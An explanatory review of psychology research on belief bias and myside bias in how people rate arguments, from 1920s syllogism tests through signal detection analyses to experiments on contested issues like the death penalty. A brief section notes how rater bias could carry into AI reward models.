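# Myside bias and belief bias in how people judge the strength of arguments

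## What people judge when they judge an argument

People tend to rate an argument as stronger when they already accept its conclusion. Psychologists have studied this for about a century, mostly under two names. Researchers call it *belief bias* when they ask people whether a conclusion follows logically from given statements, and *myside bias* when they ask people to weigh everyday arguments about politics, health or morals. The two lines of research only partly overlap, and it isn't always obvious that the people studied are making a mistake. The subject has recently gained practical relevance because AI companies train their systems partly on people's judgments of which answers are better, and many answers contain arguments.

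### One argument, four questions

In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) gave students at the University of Michigan short arguments for and against the death penalty. One was roughly that a state with the death penalty runs some risk of sentencing innocent people to death, so it should abolish the penalty. The opposing argument was that a death sentence ensures that the person will never commit another crime, so the state should keep the penalty. Each argument has one premise (the reason offered) and one conclusion.

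Suppose Ruth wants abolition and Carl doesn't, and each rates the abolition argument from 1 (very weak) to 7 (very strong). Ruth gives it a 6 and Carl gives it a 3. What were they judging?

They might have asked whether the conclusion follows. In logic, an argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are, a property that Pfeifer and Schmid (2025), in *Störring and Lindworsky*, call truth-preservation. Validity is all or nothing, and the abolition argument is invalid because Carl can accept that the penalty puts innocent people at risk and still want to keep it without contradicting himself. Ruth could make the argument valid by adding a premise, such as that a state should abolish any punishment that might fall on an innocent person, but that premise would also require abolishing prisons. The opposing argument that Carl favors is invalid too, as are most arguments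 people make in ordinary life.

Or they might have asked whether the premise is true. Ruth and Carl may well agree that it is, since courts do sometimes convict the wrong person. Philosophers call an argument *sound* when it is valid and all its premises are true. Psychologists who study everyday arguments use the word more loosely. *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness* (Wolfe and Kurby, 2016) uses three criteria from earlier work by Voss and colleagues: the reason must be acceptable on its own, it must support the claim, and the argument should take likely counterarguments into account. Wolfe and Kurby's experiments deal only with the second criterion, support. In one of their unsound examples, the claim is that television violence causes real violence, and the reason given is that children who watch violent programs often comment on them while watching.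 Children may well do this, but it has no bearing on the claim.

*Argument strength* is the degree to which the stated reasons support the conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. Edwards and Smith told their students that strength meant "the extent to which the conclusion follows from the premise", and reminded them that agreeing with a conclusion is different from finding the argument for it strong. The word "follows" comes from logic, but a seven-point scale only makes sense for support, because an argument is either valid or invalid.

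The remaining question is whether the argument persuades *me*, and the answer depends on everything else I believe. Carl could think the abolition argument quite strong and still keep his view, because he thinks the argument about future crimes is stronger. Ruth doesn't change her mind either, because she already agreed with the conclusion. The wording of a scale can blur the difference between strength and persuasion. In a 1979 experiment, Lord, Ross and Lepper asked supporters and opponents of the death penalty how convincing they found two studies of whether it deters murder. Edwards and Smith read the answers as judgments of strength, separate from the participants' final beliefs, but some participants may have been reporting whether the studies persuaded them.

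Researchers sometimes deliberately combine questions about an argument's reasons with questions about whether its conclusion is true. In *Does "putting on your thinking cap" reduce myside bias*, Drummond and Fischhoff (2019) had Americans read a news-style article about a study of the Affordable Care Act, the contested health insurance law of 2010, and rate how much they agreed with six statements. One was that the researchers had conducted the study carefully, which concerns the reasons. Another was that the study reflected the law's true effect on young adults' health care, which is close to asking whether the conclusion is true. Answers to the six statements were so strongly correlated that Drummond and Fischhoff averaged them into one score. Readers who thought the study was careful may have had good reason to agree with the other statements too, or readers may have formed one overall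 impression and based all six answers on it.

Nobody can tell from Carl's 3 which question he answered, but experimenters can measure the gap between people like Ruth and people like Carl. This report calls that gap the *agreement effect*, a name that doesn't prejudge its cause. It is the rating advantage that an argument gets because the rater accepts its conclusion. (Edwards and Smith call it the "prior belief effect".) To measure it well, an experimenter also needs ratings of the counterpart argument. If Ruth gives 6 to both the argument for abolition and the argument against it, she may just be a generous marker. If she gives them 6 and 3 while Carl gives them 3 and 6, generosity can't explain the difference.

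The term leaves open whether Ruth or Carl has done anything wrong. Someone with good grounds for thinking a conclusion false arguably has some reason to suspect the argument for it. The word "bias" implies a mistake, so it matters what myside bias and belief bias each cover.

### Belief bias and myside bias

*Belief bias* is judging whether a conclusion follows from its premises by how believable it is. For example, the argument "all birds can fly, penguins are birds, therefore penguins can fly" is valid, although its first premise is false. Someone who calls it invalid because penguins can't fly is judging whether the conclusion is true instead of whether it follows. The argument "all birds lay eggs, sparrows lay eggs, therefore sparrows are birds" is invalid even though its premises and conclusion are true. Trout also lay eggs, so the same reasoning would make them birds. Both arguments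 are *syllogisms*, deductive arguments with two premises and a conclusion, which researchers usually use to study the bias. *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (Evans, Barston and Pollard, 1983) describes the bias as a tendency to endorse believed conclusions and reject disbelieved ones regardless of validity.

*Myside bias* is evaluating, producing or testing arguments in a way that favors one's own prior opinions and attitudes. Carl shows it if he finds flaws in the abolition argument that he would have overlooked in an argument for his own side, or if he lists eight reasons for his side and only one for Ruth's.

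The most useful difference between belief bias and myside bias is the task people are given. When people judge whether an argument is valid, logic determines the correct answer, so an experimenter can count errors. Ratings of an argument's general quality have no such standard. Experimenters can show that two people's ratings differ and that each person favors one side, but they need a further argument to establish that either person is wrong.

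The beliefs usually differ as well. The typical syllogism study uses ordinary knowledge in which people have little personal stake, such as the fact that cigarettes are addictive. Wolfe and Kurby contrast statements that are merely believable with the "deeply held opinion" they wanted to study, in their case about spanking and television violence. A *conviction* here means a belief that someone is committed to and ties to their values, and that evidence alone cannot easily settle. Carl's view of the death penalty is probably one.

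Studies also differ in their instructions. Evans and colleagues told participants to treat everything in the passage as true and to answer "yes" only if the conclusion necessarily followed. They were asking for *decoupling*, which means setting aside one's own belief about a conclusion while assessing the argument for it. Experimenters who study everyday arguments often don't ask for this. They ask raters for a grade and let them work out what should count.

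These contrasts describe typical studies, but exceptions are easy to find. Edwards and Smith used everyday arguments about convictions, yet explicitly told people to set aside whether they agreed. The psychologist Keith Stanovich reports in Quillette's *The Bias That Divides Us* that liberals find it easier than conservatives to judge a valid syllogism correctly when it concludes that marijuana should be legal, while conservatives find it easier when the conclusion is that no one has the right to end the life of a fetus. This result could be called either myside bias or belief bias, because the task is to judge validity but the belief is a conviction.

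Wolfe and Kurby cite one finding in favor of keeping "myside bias" and "belief bias" as separate terms. In 2012 Thompson and Evans found that how much belief bias a person showed on formal problems did not predict how much bias they showed on informal ones. Noisy measurement can also produce a null result like that, so it isn't decisive, but it does count against treating syllogism studies as a substitute for studies of everyday argument. Edwards and Smith had already suggested why the two biases might differ. Most theories of deduction at the time explained belief bias as a shortcut: when a problem is too hard to reason through, people fall back on whether the conclusion sounds right. The arguments Edwards and Smith tested had a single premise and were not hard. On their account, people worked harder when an argument conflicted with their beliefs, searching their memories for material against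 it.

*Confirmation bias* is the wider category. The psychologist Raymond Nickerson uses it as a generic term for several narrower ideas that all involve the "inappropriate bolstering of hypotheses or beliefs whose truth is in question". It doesn't require a stake in the outcome. A mechanic who suspects the battery and tests only the battery shows confirmation bias even if she would be just as happy to find a loose wire. For Drummond and Fischhoff, myside bias favors positions that a person *wants* to be true, whereas confirmation bias can favor any existing belief, expectation or hypothesis. Belief bias also fits somewhat loosely under confirmation bias, since a person who accepts a bad argument for a familiar fact is bolstering a belief, though not one that anybody had questioned.

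### Where the terms came from

Researchers ran experiments on deduction before they asked how belief affects it. Pfeifer and Schmid trace these experiments to Gustav Störring, who published the first in 1908. One of his questions was whether people reason by picturing things in space.

Later reviewers usually start from a 1928 monograph by Wilkins. *Reasoning Ability in Subjects of High Intelligence* (Wallace, 1970) describes Wilkins's test in detail. It had four parts, which used the same logical forms with different contents. One part used familiar words, with conclusions that were neither obviously true nor obviously false (for instance, that all of Mary's cats are black). Another used letters, as in "all X's are Y's", and a third used long unfamiliar words such as "tuscambia". The remaining part mostly paired valid arguments with plainly false conclusions and invalid arguments with plainly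 true ones. On the whole, students did best with the familiar, neutral material. Belief could also help them. Wilkins had noticed in logic classes that students who saw at once that "all horses are animals" doesn't mean all animals are horses would still infer "all y's are x's" from "all x's are y's".

In the 1940s researchers turned from plain facts to attitudes. Janis and Frick (1943), in *The relationship between attitudes toward conclusions and errors in judging logical validity*, gave 19 people a reasoning test and then asked whether they agreed with each conclusion. People made more errors on invalid arguments than on valid ones when they agreed with the conclusion, and the reverse when they disagreed. Belief bias predicts this pattern, but the sample was very small, and judging a conclusion proven may have made people readier to say afterwards that they agreed with it.

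Later readers were unimpressed by this literature as a whole. Wallace concluded that people's assumptions about the truth of a conclusion may well affect their view of its validity, but that nobody had shown a separate effect of emotion. Evans and colleagues listed eleven studies published between 1928 and 1967 and thought most of them were open to criticism. Some reported weak effects without a significance test. Others used badly worded problems, or had the same people rate believability and validity in one session, so one rating could influence the other.

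The term "myside bias" dates from the 1980s. Wolfe and Britt (2008), in *The locus of the myside bias in written argumentation*, credit it to David Perkins and his colleagues, who studied everyday reasoning and used it for a tendency to ignore evidence against a position one already favors. Researchers then measured the bias by counting reasons, so that a person shows it by giving more reasons for their own side than for the other. Wolfe and Britt object that this may not be a bias, at least in a persuasive essay, because an essayist has a position to defend and ought to have more to say for it. They count an essay as biased only if it leaves out the other side completely, as between half and two thirds of the college students in their earlier research had done.

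The dispute is about producing arguments, not rating them, but the same difficulty applies to ratings. It is easier to show that ratings are lopsided than to show that the lopsidedness is a fault.

### From ratings to training

Companies that build AI chatbots collect many ratings of this kind. A *rater* is a person who scores AI answers or compares answers to the same request and picks the one she thinks is best. These choices make up the *preference data*. Developers use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, to give higher scores to the sort of answer that raters chose. The chatbot then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read the new answers. If some feature regularly made raters prefer an answer, the reward model can learn to reward that feature, whether or not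 the developers intended it.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether the state should abolish the death penalty, and Ruth has to choose between an answer that argues for abolition and one that argues against it. The instruction "Pick the better answer" doesn't specify which of the four questions she should ask, and the preference data record only her choice. If she leans toward the answer she agrees with, and most other raters share her opinion, the finished system may come to favor that opinion and present it to users as the better-argued one.

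## Belief bias in judging whether a conclusion follows

Most modern research on belief bias builds on three experiments that Evans and colleagues ran on students at Plymouth Polytechnic in England and published in 1983.

At the time it was unclear how strong belief bias was. In *The belief-bias effect in formal reasoning*, Revlin, Leirer and colleagues (1980) attributed much apparent illogic to the way people read the premises. The main error was *conversion*, which Wilkins had noticed in logic classes, where people go from "all x's are y's" to "all y's are x's". Someone who does this may reason correctly from there and still reach a wrong answer. Since familiar content can prevent conversion, the topic of a syllogism could change people's answers even if they had no tendency to favor conclusions they believed. Revlin's participants were right 83% of the time when logic and belief agreed,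 and more than 67% of the time when the two conflicted.

Evans and colleagues doubted that the second figure measured a real conflict. In one problem from Revlin's group, the premises were that no U.S. governors belong to the Harem Club and that some Arabian sheiks do. Revlin's group treated "no Arabian sheiks are U.S. governors" as the believable answer and "some Arabian sheiks are not U.S. governors" as the logical one. But the logical answer is also true, so nobody had to set a belief aside to choose it.

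### The cigarette syllogisms

Evans and colleagues offered a single conclusion each time and asked whether it followed. One set of problems was about cigarettes. Here it is with "cheap" in place of the original "inexpensive":

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid** | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |
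| **Invalid** | No addictive things are cheap. Some cigarettes are cheap. So some addictive things are not cigarettes. | No cigarettes are cheap. Some addictive things are cheap. So some cigarettes are not addictive. |

The first argument is valid because the cheap addictive things can't be cigarettes if no cigarettes are cheap. The argument below it is invalid, but this is harder to see because its conclusion is true. If some cigarettes were cheap and the expensive ones were the only addictive things, both premises would be true but every addictive thing would be a cigarette, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

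Conversion can't cause errors here, because the "no" and "some" premises stay true when their terms are swapped. If no cigarettes are cheap, for example, then no cheap things are cigarettes. The wording also controls for *atmosphere*, a supposed tendency to accept any conclusion that sounds like its premises. A "no" premise and a "some" premise make a "some are not" conclusion sound right whether or not it follows, but all four conclusions have that form, so atmosphere favors them equally.

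To check that the conclusions differed in believability, Evans and colleagues had 32 other people rate them from 1 to 7. "Some addictive things are not cigarettes" averaged 6.25 and "some cigarettes are not addictive" averaged 2.81. They then embedded the premises in passages of about 80 words, written like newspaper articles, on smoking, police dogs, aid to poor countries and wealth. Each student in the first experiment solved four problems, one of each type and each on a different topic.

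### How often students accepted the conclusions

The table gives the percentage of answers that accepted the conclusion as following from the passage.

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

In Experiment 1, students accepted 69% of valid conclusions and 50% of invalid ones, a difference of 19 percentage points. They accepted 92% of believable conclusions and 27% of unbelievable ones, a difference of 65 points. Validity made no difference when the conclusion was believable, as students accepted 92% of both valid and invalid ones. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted 46% of valid ones and 8% of invalid ones, a difference of 38 points. Psychologists call this larger effect of validity on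 unbelievable conclusions the *logic-by-belief interaction*, and most of the theoretical argument since 1983 has been about what causes it.

Students in Experiment 1 were right only 27% of the time when logic and belief conflicted, far below the figure from Revlin's group. In the same experiment, 92% accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions. This is the best-known result, but it is also the highest of the three experiments. In the later experiments, about two thirds accepted such arguments.

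Experiment 2 tested whether the passages had distracted students from the premises, and whether having to explain each answer had changed it. One group saw only the premises, one thought aloud while working, one gave no explanation, and one repeated the original procedure. Answers did not differ reliably between the groups. Experiment 3 tested whether the students had been using logic at all. In the earlier valid problems, "some" went with the same term in the premises and the conclusion, and in the invalid problems it never did, so a student could have looked logical just by matching words. Evans and colleagues rearranged the premises of half the problems to remove this cue, and performance stayed the same. They also told students more firmly to answer "yes" if, and only if, the conclusion followed from the passage. The belief effect remained large, though the interaction now fell just short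 of statistical significance.

### What students said while they reasoned

Evans and colleagues recorded the students' explanations and, for the 48 who thought aloud, noted whether they mentioned the premises or the conclusion first. Students did best when they started from the premises and worked toward the conclusion, which happened on about a quarter of problems. They then rejected valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions 30% of the time, compared with 70% when they mentioned only the conclusion. But they still accepted invalid arguments for believable conclusions 54% of the time.

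Each student in Experiment 3 judged two valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, and those who accepted one were hardly more likely to accept the other. The conflict between logic and belief therefore seems to occur within each person, rather than between logical people and illogical ones, and either may determine the answer to a given problem.

Across the three experiments, students who accepted a valid but unbelievable conclusion cited both premises 68% of the time. Those who rejected it cited both 19% of the time and more often brought up irrelevant information. The recordings don't show whether the explanations came before or after the answers, so these students may have reasoned from the irrelevant information, or they may have rejected the conclusion on sight and then looked for something to say. Evans and colleagues thought that both happened.

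If looking at the conclusion first causes belief bias, changing the order in which people read an argument should change the bias. A follow-up experiment, *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task*, tested this prediction. In one condition, people reasoned worse when the conclusion came before the premises, but the influence of belief stayed the same. Starting from the conclusion may therefore be more a sign of belief bias than a cause of it.

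### Explanations of the interaction

One explanation, *selective scrutiny*, is that people accept a conclusion they believe and check the logic only when they don't believe it. Validity would then matter mainly for unbelievable conclusions, as it did in the 1983 study. Later writers credit this account to Evans and colleagues, who proposed it but came to doubt it because of their own recordings. If disbelief makes people check the logic, students should have mentioned the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. But the share who never mentioned them was 43% for believable conclusions and 38% for unbelievable ones.

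Evans and colleagues preferred two other possibilities. One was that belief may have had a stronger effect on the believable conclusions because the materials were unbalanced. Believable conclusions scored near the top of the rating scale, while unbelievable ones averaged only about a point below the middle. The other possibility is now known as *misinterpreted necessity*. In the invalid cigarette arguments, the premises neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out. People who don't fully grasp that a valid conclusion *must* be true may treat such cases as open and judge them by whether they believe the conclusion.

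This second possibility predicts that the interaction should disappear when the premises rule the conclusion out, as when someone argues from "no cigarettes are cheap" and "some addictive things are cheap" to "all addictive things are cigarettes", because nothing is left open. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, 1992) used only problems where the premises either proved the conclusion or ruled it out, and the interaction did disappear. But when Barston (1986), in *An Investigation into Belief Biases in Reasoning*, gave people extended instruction on what necessity means, the interaction survived. Barston, who had worked on the 1983 experiments, therefore favored selective scrutiny. The two results are compatible if people understand necessity when someone explains it but still fail to check for it.

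The *mental models* account describes how that failure might happen. People picture a situation in which the premises are true and check whether the conclusion is true in it. For the invalid argument with a believable conclusion, the first picture might contain some cheap cigarettes and, separately, some expensive addictive things that aren't cigarettes, which makes the conclusion true. To find the flaw, a person has to picture another situation, such as one where expensive cigarettes are the only addictive things. People who already believe the conclusion stop at the first picture, while people who disbelieve it keep looking for a counterexample. If the premises rule a conclusion out, every correct picture refutes it, so stopping early doesn't cause a mistake. This explains why Newstead and colleagues saw the interaction disappear, and their three further experiments led them to prefer this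 account to misinterpreted necessity.

Extra checking can't fully explain the bias, though. Evans, Handley and Harper (2001), in *Necessity, possibility and belief*, added abstract and neutral conclusions as a baseline to see whether people overaccept conclusions they believe or overreject ones they don't. They found some overacceptance, but also a marked tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions. This tendency appeared on every kind of syllogism, including valid ones, where more careful checking should make people more likely to accept the conclusion. Quayle and Ball (1997), in *Subjective confidence and the belief bias effect in syllogistic reasoning*, also concluded that the bias is mainly a reluctance to accept unbelievable arguments. Their participants were more confident in their answers on valid problems than on invalid ones, whatever the conclusion. Quayle and Ball took this to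 mean that invalid problems are harder to process, and based their explanation of the interaction on that difference.

A simpler possibility is that belief doesn't change how people reason, and they just need less convincing to say "valid" when they believe the conclusion. It isn't obvious how this *response bias* could produce an interaction, since one might expect it to raise acceptance equally for valid and invalid arguments. Whether it does depends on how one measures the rise.

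### Separating discrimination from response bias

*Signal detection theory* attributes an acceptance rate to two things, *discrimination* and response bias. It assumes that each argument gives the reader an impression of strength. Valid arguments make a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so those from valid and invalid arguments form two overlapping bell curves. The reader says "valid" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold called the *criterion*. Discrimination is the distance between the centers of the two curves, and measures how well the reader can tell valid arguments from invalid ones. Response bias is the position of the criterion.

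Let H be the share of valid arguments that people accept (the hit rate) and F the share of invalid ones they accept (the false-alarm rate). If the curves are equally wide, then:

discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area to its left, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The unit is one standard deviation. The criterion is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, and a negative value means the reader is lenient.

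Someone whose discrimination is always exactly 1 would accept 50% of valid arguments and 16% of invalid ones under a fairly strict criterion, a gap of 34 points. If she lowered her criterion by two standard deviations, she would accept 98% and 84%, a gap of 14 points. The gap shrinks because acceptance can't rise above 100%, even though she tells valid from invalid arguments equally well in both cases. An analyst who compares percentage gaps would wrongly conclude that she reasons worse when she is lenient.

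So the interaction of 1983 might be an artifact. Here is the calculation for Experiment 1:

| Conclusion | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 0.92 | 0.92 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | −1.4 |
| Unbelievable | 0.46 | 0.08 | −0.1 | −1.4 | 1.3 | 0.75 |

The criterion moves by more than two standard deviations, which is a very large response bias. But discrimination differs too, so the interaction remains after the correction. On these numbers, the students couldn't tell valid from invalid arguments at all when they believed the conclusion, but could do so moderately well when they didn't.

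This is only an illustration, because each rate comes from 24 answers and three of the four rates are close to 0 or 100%, where a single answer changes z a lot. The 92% is 22 students out of 24. If one more student had accepted the valid believable conclusion and one fewer the invalid believable one, and if one fewer had accepted the valid unbelievable conclusion and one more the invalid unbelievable one, only four of the 96 answers would change, but the two discrimination scores would become about 0.6 and 0.9. If all 24 had accepted the valid believable conclusion, the formula would have given no finite answer.

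The rates in the later experiments are less extreme. The same formula gives discrimination of about 0.7 for believable conclusions and 1.4 for unbelievable ones in Experiment 2, and about 0.9 and 1.6 in Experiment 3. These differences are smaller than in Experiment 1 but not trivial.

Pooling different people's answers can also understate how well they tell valid from invalid arguments. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give the example of two people, one strict and one lenient, who both have a discrimination of 1. On average, they accept 57% of valid arguments and 28% of invalid ones, which gives a discrimination of only 0.76. If people varied more in leniency when they believed the conclusion than when they didn't, pooling alone could make them look worse at judging believable arguments.

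### Does belief change reasoning?

If belief affects only response bias, a rater who agrees with a conclusion gives higher ratings to both good and bad arguments for it, but can still tell which of two arguments for it is better. If belief also lowers discrimination, she is worse at telling which is better.

Yes and no answers alone can't decide between rival accounts of belief bias without further assumptions. Klauer, Musch and Naumer (2000), in *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning*, reviewed 22 earlier studies and concluded that the data were too sparse to separate the accounts. Each level of believability gives two numbers, a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, and their model had more unknowns than that. In the model, a person either works out whether an argument is valid or fails to and guesses. To estimate the unknowns, Klauer and colleagues told different groups that one sixth, half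 or five sixths of the problems were valid, assuming that this would change how people guessed but not how they reasoned. On this analysis, believability did affect reasoning, as nearly every theory at the time implied.

Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010), in *Assessing the Belief Bias Effect with ROCs*, reached the opposite conclusion. They asked people how confident they were in each answer. Counting only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances, then adding the next most confident, and so on, gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate at each step. Plotting these pairs produces a *receiver operating characteristic*, or ROC. The usual comparison of percentage gaps assumes that this plot is a straight line. Dube and colleagues found a curve, as signal detection theory predicts, and the points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on roughly the same one. This means that people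 told valid from invalid arguments about equally well in both cases, but were readier to say "valid" when they believed the conclusion.

This threatened almost thirty years of theory, and critics raised several objections, including that confidence ratings might not trace the same curve as yes-or-no answers and that Dube and colleagues had pooled their participants. Trippas and colleagues, who included Dube, addressed the pooling by collecting the individual answers of 993 people from 22 sets of confidence data (not the 22 studies that Klauer and colleagues had used). They then fitted a model that allowed for differences between people, problems and studies. Average discrimination was 0.62 for believable conclusions and 0.67 for unbelievable ones. The data were about seven times as likely if the true difference was practically zero as they were under the alternative.

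The calculation on the 1983 table assumes that the curves are equally wide, and the same analysis supported that assumption. Trippas and colleagues also tested it without confidence ratings. They showed 125 people online sets of two, three or four arguments and asked them to pick either the only valid argument or the only invalid one. If the curves are equally wide, the two tasks should be equally hard, and accuracy was similar on both.

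Chance and pooling may account for some of the difference in discrimination in the 1983 experiments. Trippas and colleagues suggest that results in this field also vary because people may approach syllogisms differently when they expect many of them. The students in 1983 solved four or eight problems each, while most people in the confidence studies solved 32 or more. An average near zero can also result from opposite differences that cancel out. According to a 2014 commentary, *The neural correlates of belief bias*, Trippas and others found in 2013 that believability did affect accuracy in some conditions, including complex syllogisms and unlimited time. In one of the larger studies in the 2018 analysis, the more reflective participants discriminated better when the conclusion was unbelievable, while the less reflective ones, if anything, did slightly worse.

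Even if belief doesn't affect discrimination, "response bias" may be the wrong name for the effect that remains. A believable conclusion could lower the criterion, or it could make every argument for it *seem* stronger, valid or not, while the criterion stays put. In the second case, both curves would shift by the same amount, and the acceptance rates would be exactly the same as if the criterion had dropped. Ruth, who favors abolishing the death penalty, may have a lower standard for accepting an argument for abolition than Carl does, or the argument may seem stronger to her than to him. In standard signal detection theory, no pattern of answers can separate these two explanations, so Trippas and colleagues decline to call their own result a response bias.

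In *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017) tried to test whether belief makes arguments seem stronger or changes the criterion people use to accept them. In most experiments each person sees a mix of believable and unbelievable conclusions. If people's criterion depended on believability, they would have to reset it from one problem to the next, which memory research suggests they often don't do. Stephens and colleagues therefore gave 40 students only believable conclusions and 39 others only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if belief only makes arguments seem stronger, each group would set its criterion to suit the arguments it saw, and the two groups would have the same acceptance rates. Instead, the rates differed about as much as in the mixed version. The believable group accepted 82% of valid and 58% of invalid arguments, and the unbelievable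 group accepted 75% and 34%.

Stephens and colleagues concluded that belief moves the criterion, and restated the case in the journal article *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019). Their inference assumes that people adjust to the arguments they see. A student who arrives with a fixed idea of how convincing a valid argument should feel would accept believable arguments more often in either design, because they feel more convincing. The finding of equal discrimination also depends on the model. Applying the simple formula above to the pooled rates of these two groups gives discrimination of about 0.7 and 1.1, whereas the model that Stephens and colleagues fitted to the answers and confidence ratings together showed no difference.

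Winiger, Singmann and Kellen (2018), in *Measuring Belief Bias with Ternary Response Sets*, revisited the idea that people either detect whether an argument is valid or guess. They added a third answer, "I don't know", which made it possible to estimate the unknowns without confidence ratings or misleading hints about how many problems are valid. Their 354 online participants solved eight syllogisms each. When people failed to detect whether an argument was valid and answered anyway, they said "yes" about 70% of the time for believable conclusions and about 40% of the time for unbelievable ones. The evidence for this difference was strong, but the data were inconclusive on whether belief also changed how often people correctly detected whether an argument was valid.

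In this model, however, reasoning can only lead to correct answers, so every error counts as a guess. People can reason badly, for example by picturing one situation that fits the premises, seeing that the believable conclusion is true in it, and stopping there. In the model, the resulting error would count as a biased guess.

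## Myside bias in rating everyday arguments

Everyday arguments have no established correct rating, so most experiments on myside bias compare the ratings of people who disagree. Lord, Ross and Lepper published the most famous of these experiments in 1979. They chose people who believed that the death penalty deters murder and people who believed that it doesn't, and had all of them read about two studies. One study found evidence of deterrence, such as a lower murder rate after a state introduced the penalty, and the other found evidence against it. Each description came with criticisms of the study and replies to those criticisms.

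Believers in deterrence found the study that supported it more convincing, while disbelievers found the opposing study more convincing. This is an agreement effect, since everyone had read the same material. Edwards and Smith note that the experiment is better known for the claim that the two groups' views ended up further apart than they had started.

### Whether balanced evidence drives people apart

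Psychologists call this *attitude polarization*. Edwards and Smith think it follows logically from the ratings. If Ruth thinks the study for her side is strong and the study against it is weak, she has on balance gained evidence for her view, and Carl has likewise gained evidence for his. But this follows only if people add up new evidence in that way. Ruth may have heard her own side's argument so often that she learns nothing new from it, while a weak but unfamiliar argument for the other side moves her a little toward Carl's view.

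The evidence for polarization in the 1979 experiment is also weak. Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, point out that Lord and his colleagues asked participants whether their views had become more extreme, rather than comparing their attitudes before and after the reading. Someone who has just criticized the other side's study may well feel surer of their opinion and still give the same answer as before. Several teams in the 1990s measured attitudes directly at both points and did not find polarization.

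Taber and Lodge suspected that the earlier experiments were flawed. Many had used dry material that gave people little reason to get defensive. Many had also measured attitudes with a single question, on which a person who starts at the end of the scale can't give a more extreme answer later. Taber and Lodge instead used arguments from interest groups and party platforms, including material from the National Rifle Association, and measured attitudes with six questions. They ran two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, with a total of 262 students at Stony Brook University.

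The researchers tested for polarization by estimating the slope that relates later attitudes to earlier ones. A slope of 1 means people stay as far apart as they were, while a slope of 1.27 means two people who start 10 points apart end up almost 13 points apart. After rating arguments about affirmative action, the third of students who knew most about politics had a slope of 1.27, and the third with the strongest attitudes had a slope of 1.30. On gun control the slopes were 1.15 and 1.21, and neither differed significantly from 1 at the 5% level. Students with weak attitudes didn't polarize on either issue. Polarization also appeared among the students whose ratings were most one-sided, but not among the more even-handed ones.

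Each slope comes from only about 40 people, so this is modest evidence that some people polarize when they know and care a lot about an issue. The effect on ratings is much easier to reproduce.

### The disconfirmation model

Lord and his colleagues suggested that people scrutinize evidence that contradicts their beliefs but accept supporting evidence at face value. Edwards and Smith turned this idea into a step-by-step model.

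Suppose Carl, who supports the death penalty, reads that the state should abolish it because it puts innocent people at risk. The argument automatically brings related material to mind, including his own opinion. If he agreed with the argument, he would rate it right away. Because he disagrees, he deliberately searches his memory for something to undermine it. He might remember evidence against the premise (appeal courts catch many mistakes, say) or against the conclusion (executed murderers can't kill again). He then rates the argument based on what he has found and anything else he has noticed about it, possibly including points in its favor.

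Ruth reads the same argument but, unlike Carl, doesn't search for objections. In this model, the two could therefore disagree even if both fairly weigh the considerations they have in mind. The model doesn't include a motive for searching. People might want to protect their self-esteem, to be consistent, or to be accurate.

Edwards and Smith compared their model with two others. The first, *differential storage*, holds that people have mostly stored material that favors their own side, so whatever comes to mind will favor it too. Edwards and Smith describe the second, by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, as holding that people search memory for support for their own position no matter which argument they are reading.

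| Account | Number of thoughts about a disagreeable argument, compared with an agreeable one | Time spent on it |
|---|---|---|
| Disconfirmation | More | Longer |
| Differential storage | The same | No clear prediction |
| Kunda's account | The same | The same |

All three accounts predict that most of a person's thoughts will favor their own side, so finding that Carl mainly thinks of objections to abolition wouldn't show which account is right. Edwards and Smith therefore had to measure how much people thought and how long they took.

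### Seven issues and fourteen arguments

First, 112 students filled in a questionnaire of 45 statements. From these statements, the researchers picked seven issues that divided the students fairly evenly. The issues were the death penalty, hitting a child, hiring quotas for minorities, parental consent for minors' abortions, adoption by gay and lesbian couples, death sentences for murderers under 16, and random alcohol checks on drivers.

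Four to six weeks later, 54 of the students came back for Experiment 1. Each read 14 one-premise arguments on a computer, one for each side of each issue, and rated their strength from 1 to 7. The computer recorded how long they kept each premise and conclusion on the screen. The students then saw one conclusion per issue again and had three minutes to list the thoughts that came to mind. Two judges, who didn't know what the students believed, sorted the thoughts into those that supported the conclusion and those that refuted it.

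On five of the seven issues, students rated arguments that conflicted with their opinion about half as high as arguments that agreed with it. They also took longer to read the conflicting arguments on those issues. They listed significantly more thoughts about conflicting conclusions on three issues, and the difference went the same way on two others. Most of these extra thoughts were objections. Students who disagreed with the conclusion listed twice as many objections as supporting points on three issues, and over three times as many on two more.

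The main analysis included only students with fairly strong opinions. Among students with milder opinions, the correlation between opinion and rating was in the expected direction for all 14 arguments but was statistically significant for only four.

The two exceptions were death sentences for minors and alcohol checks. Edwards and Smith suggest that students were less familiar with these issues and less motivated to defend their views on them. Their questionnaire only weakly supports this explanation. The death penalty and gay adoption both produced large effects, but on average students felt no more strongly about the death penalty than about alcohol checks, and they claimed barely more knowledge of gay adoption than of either exception.

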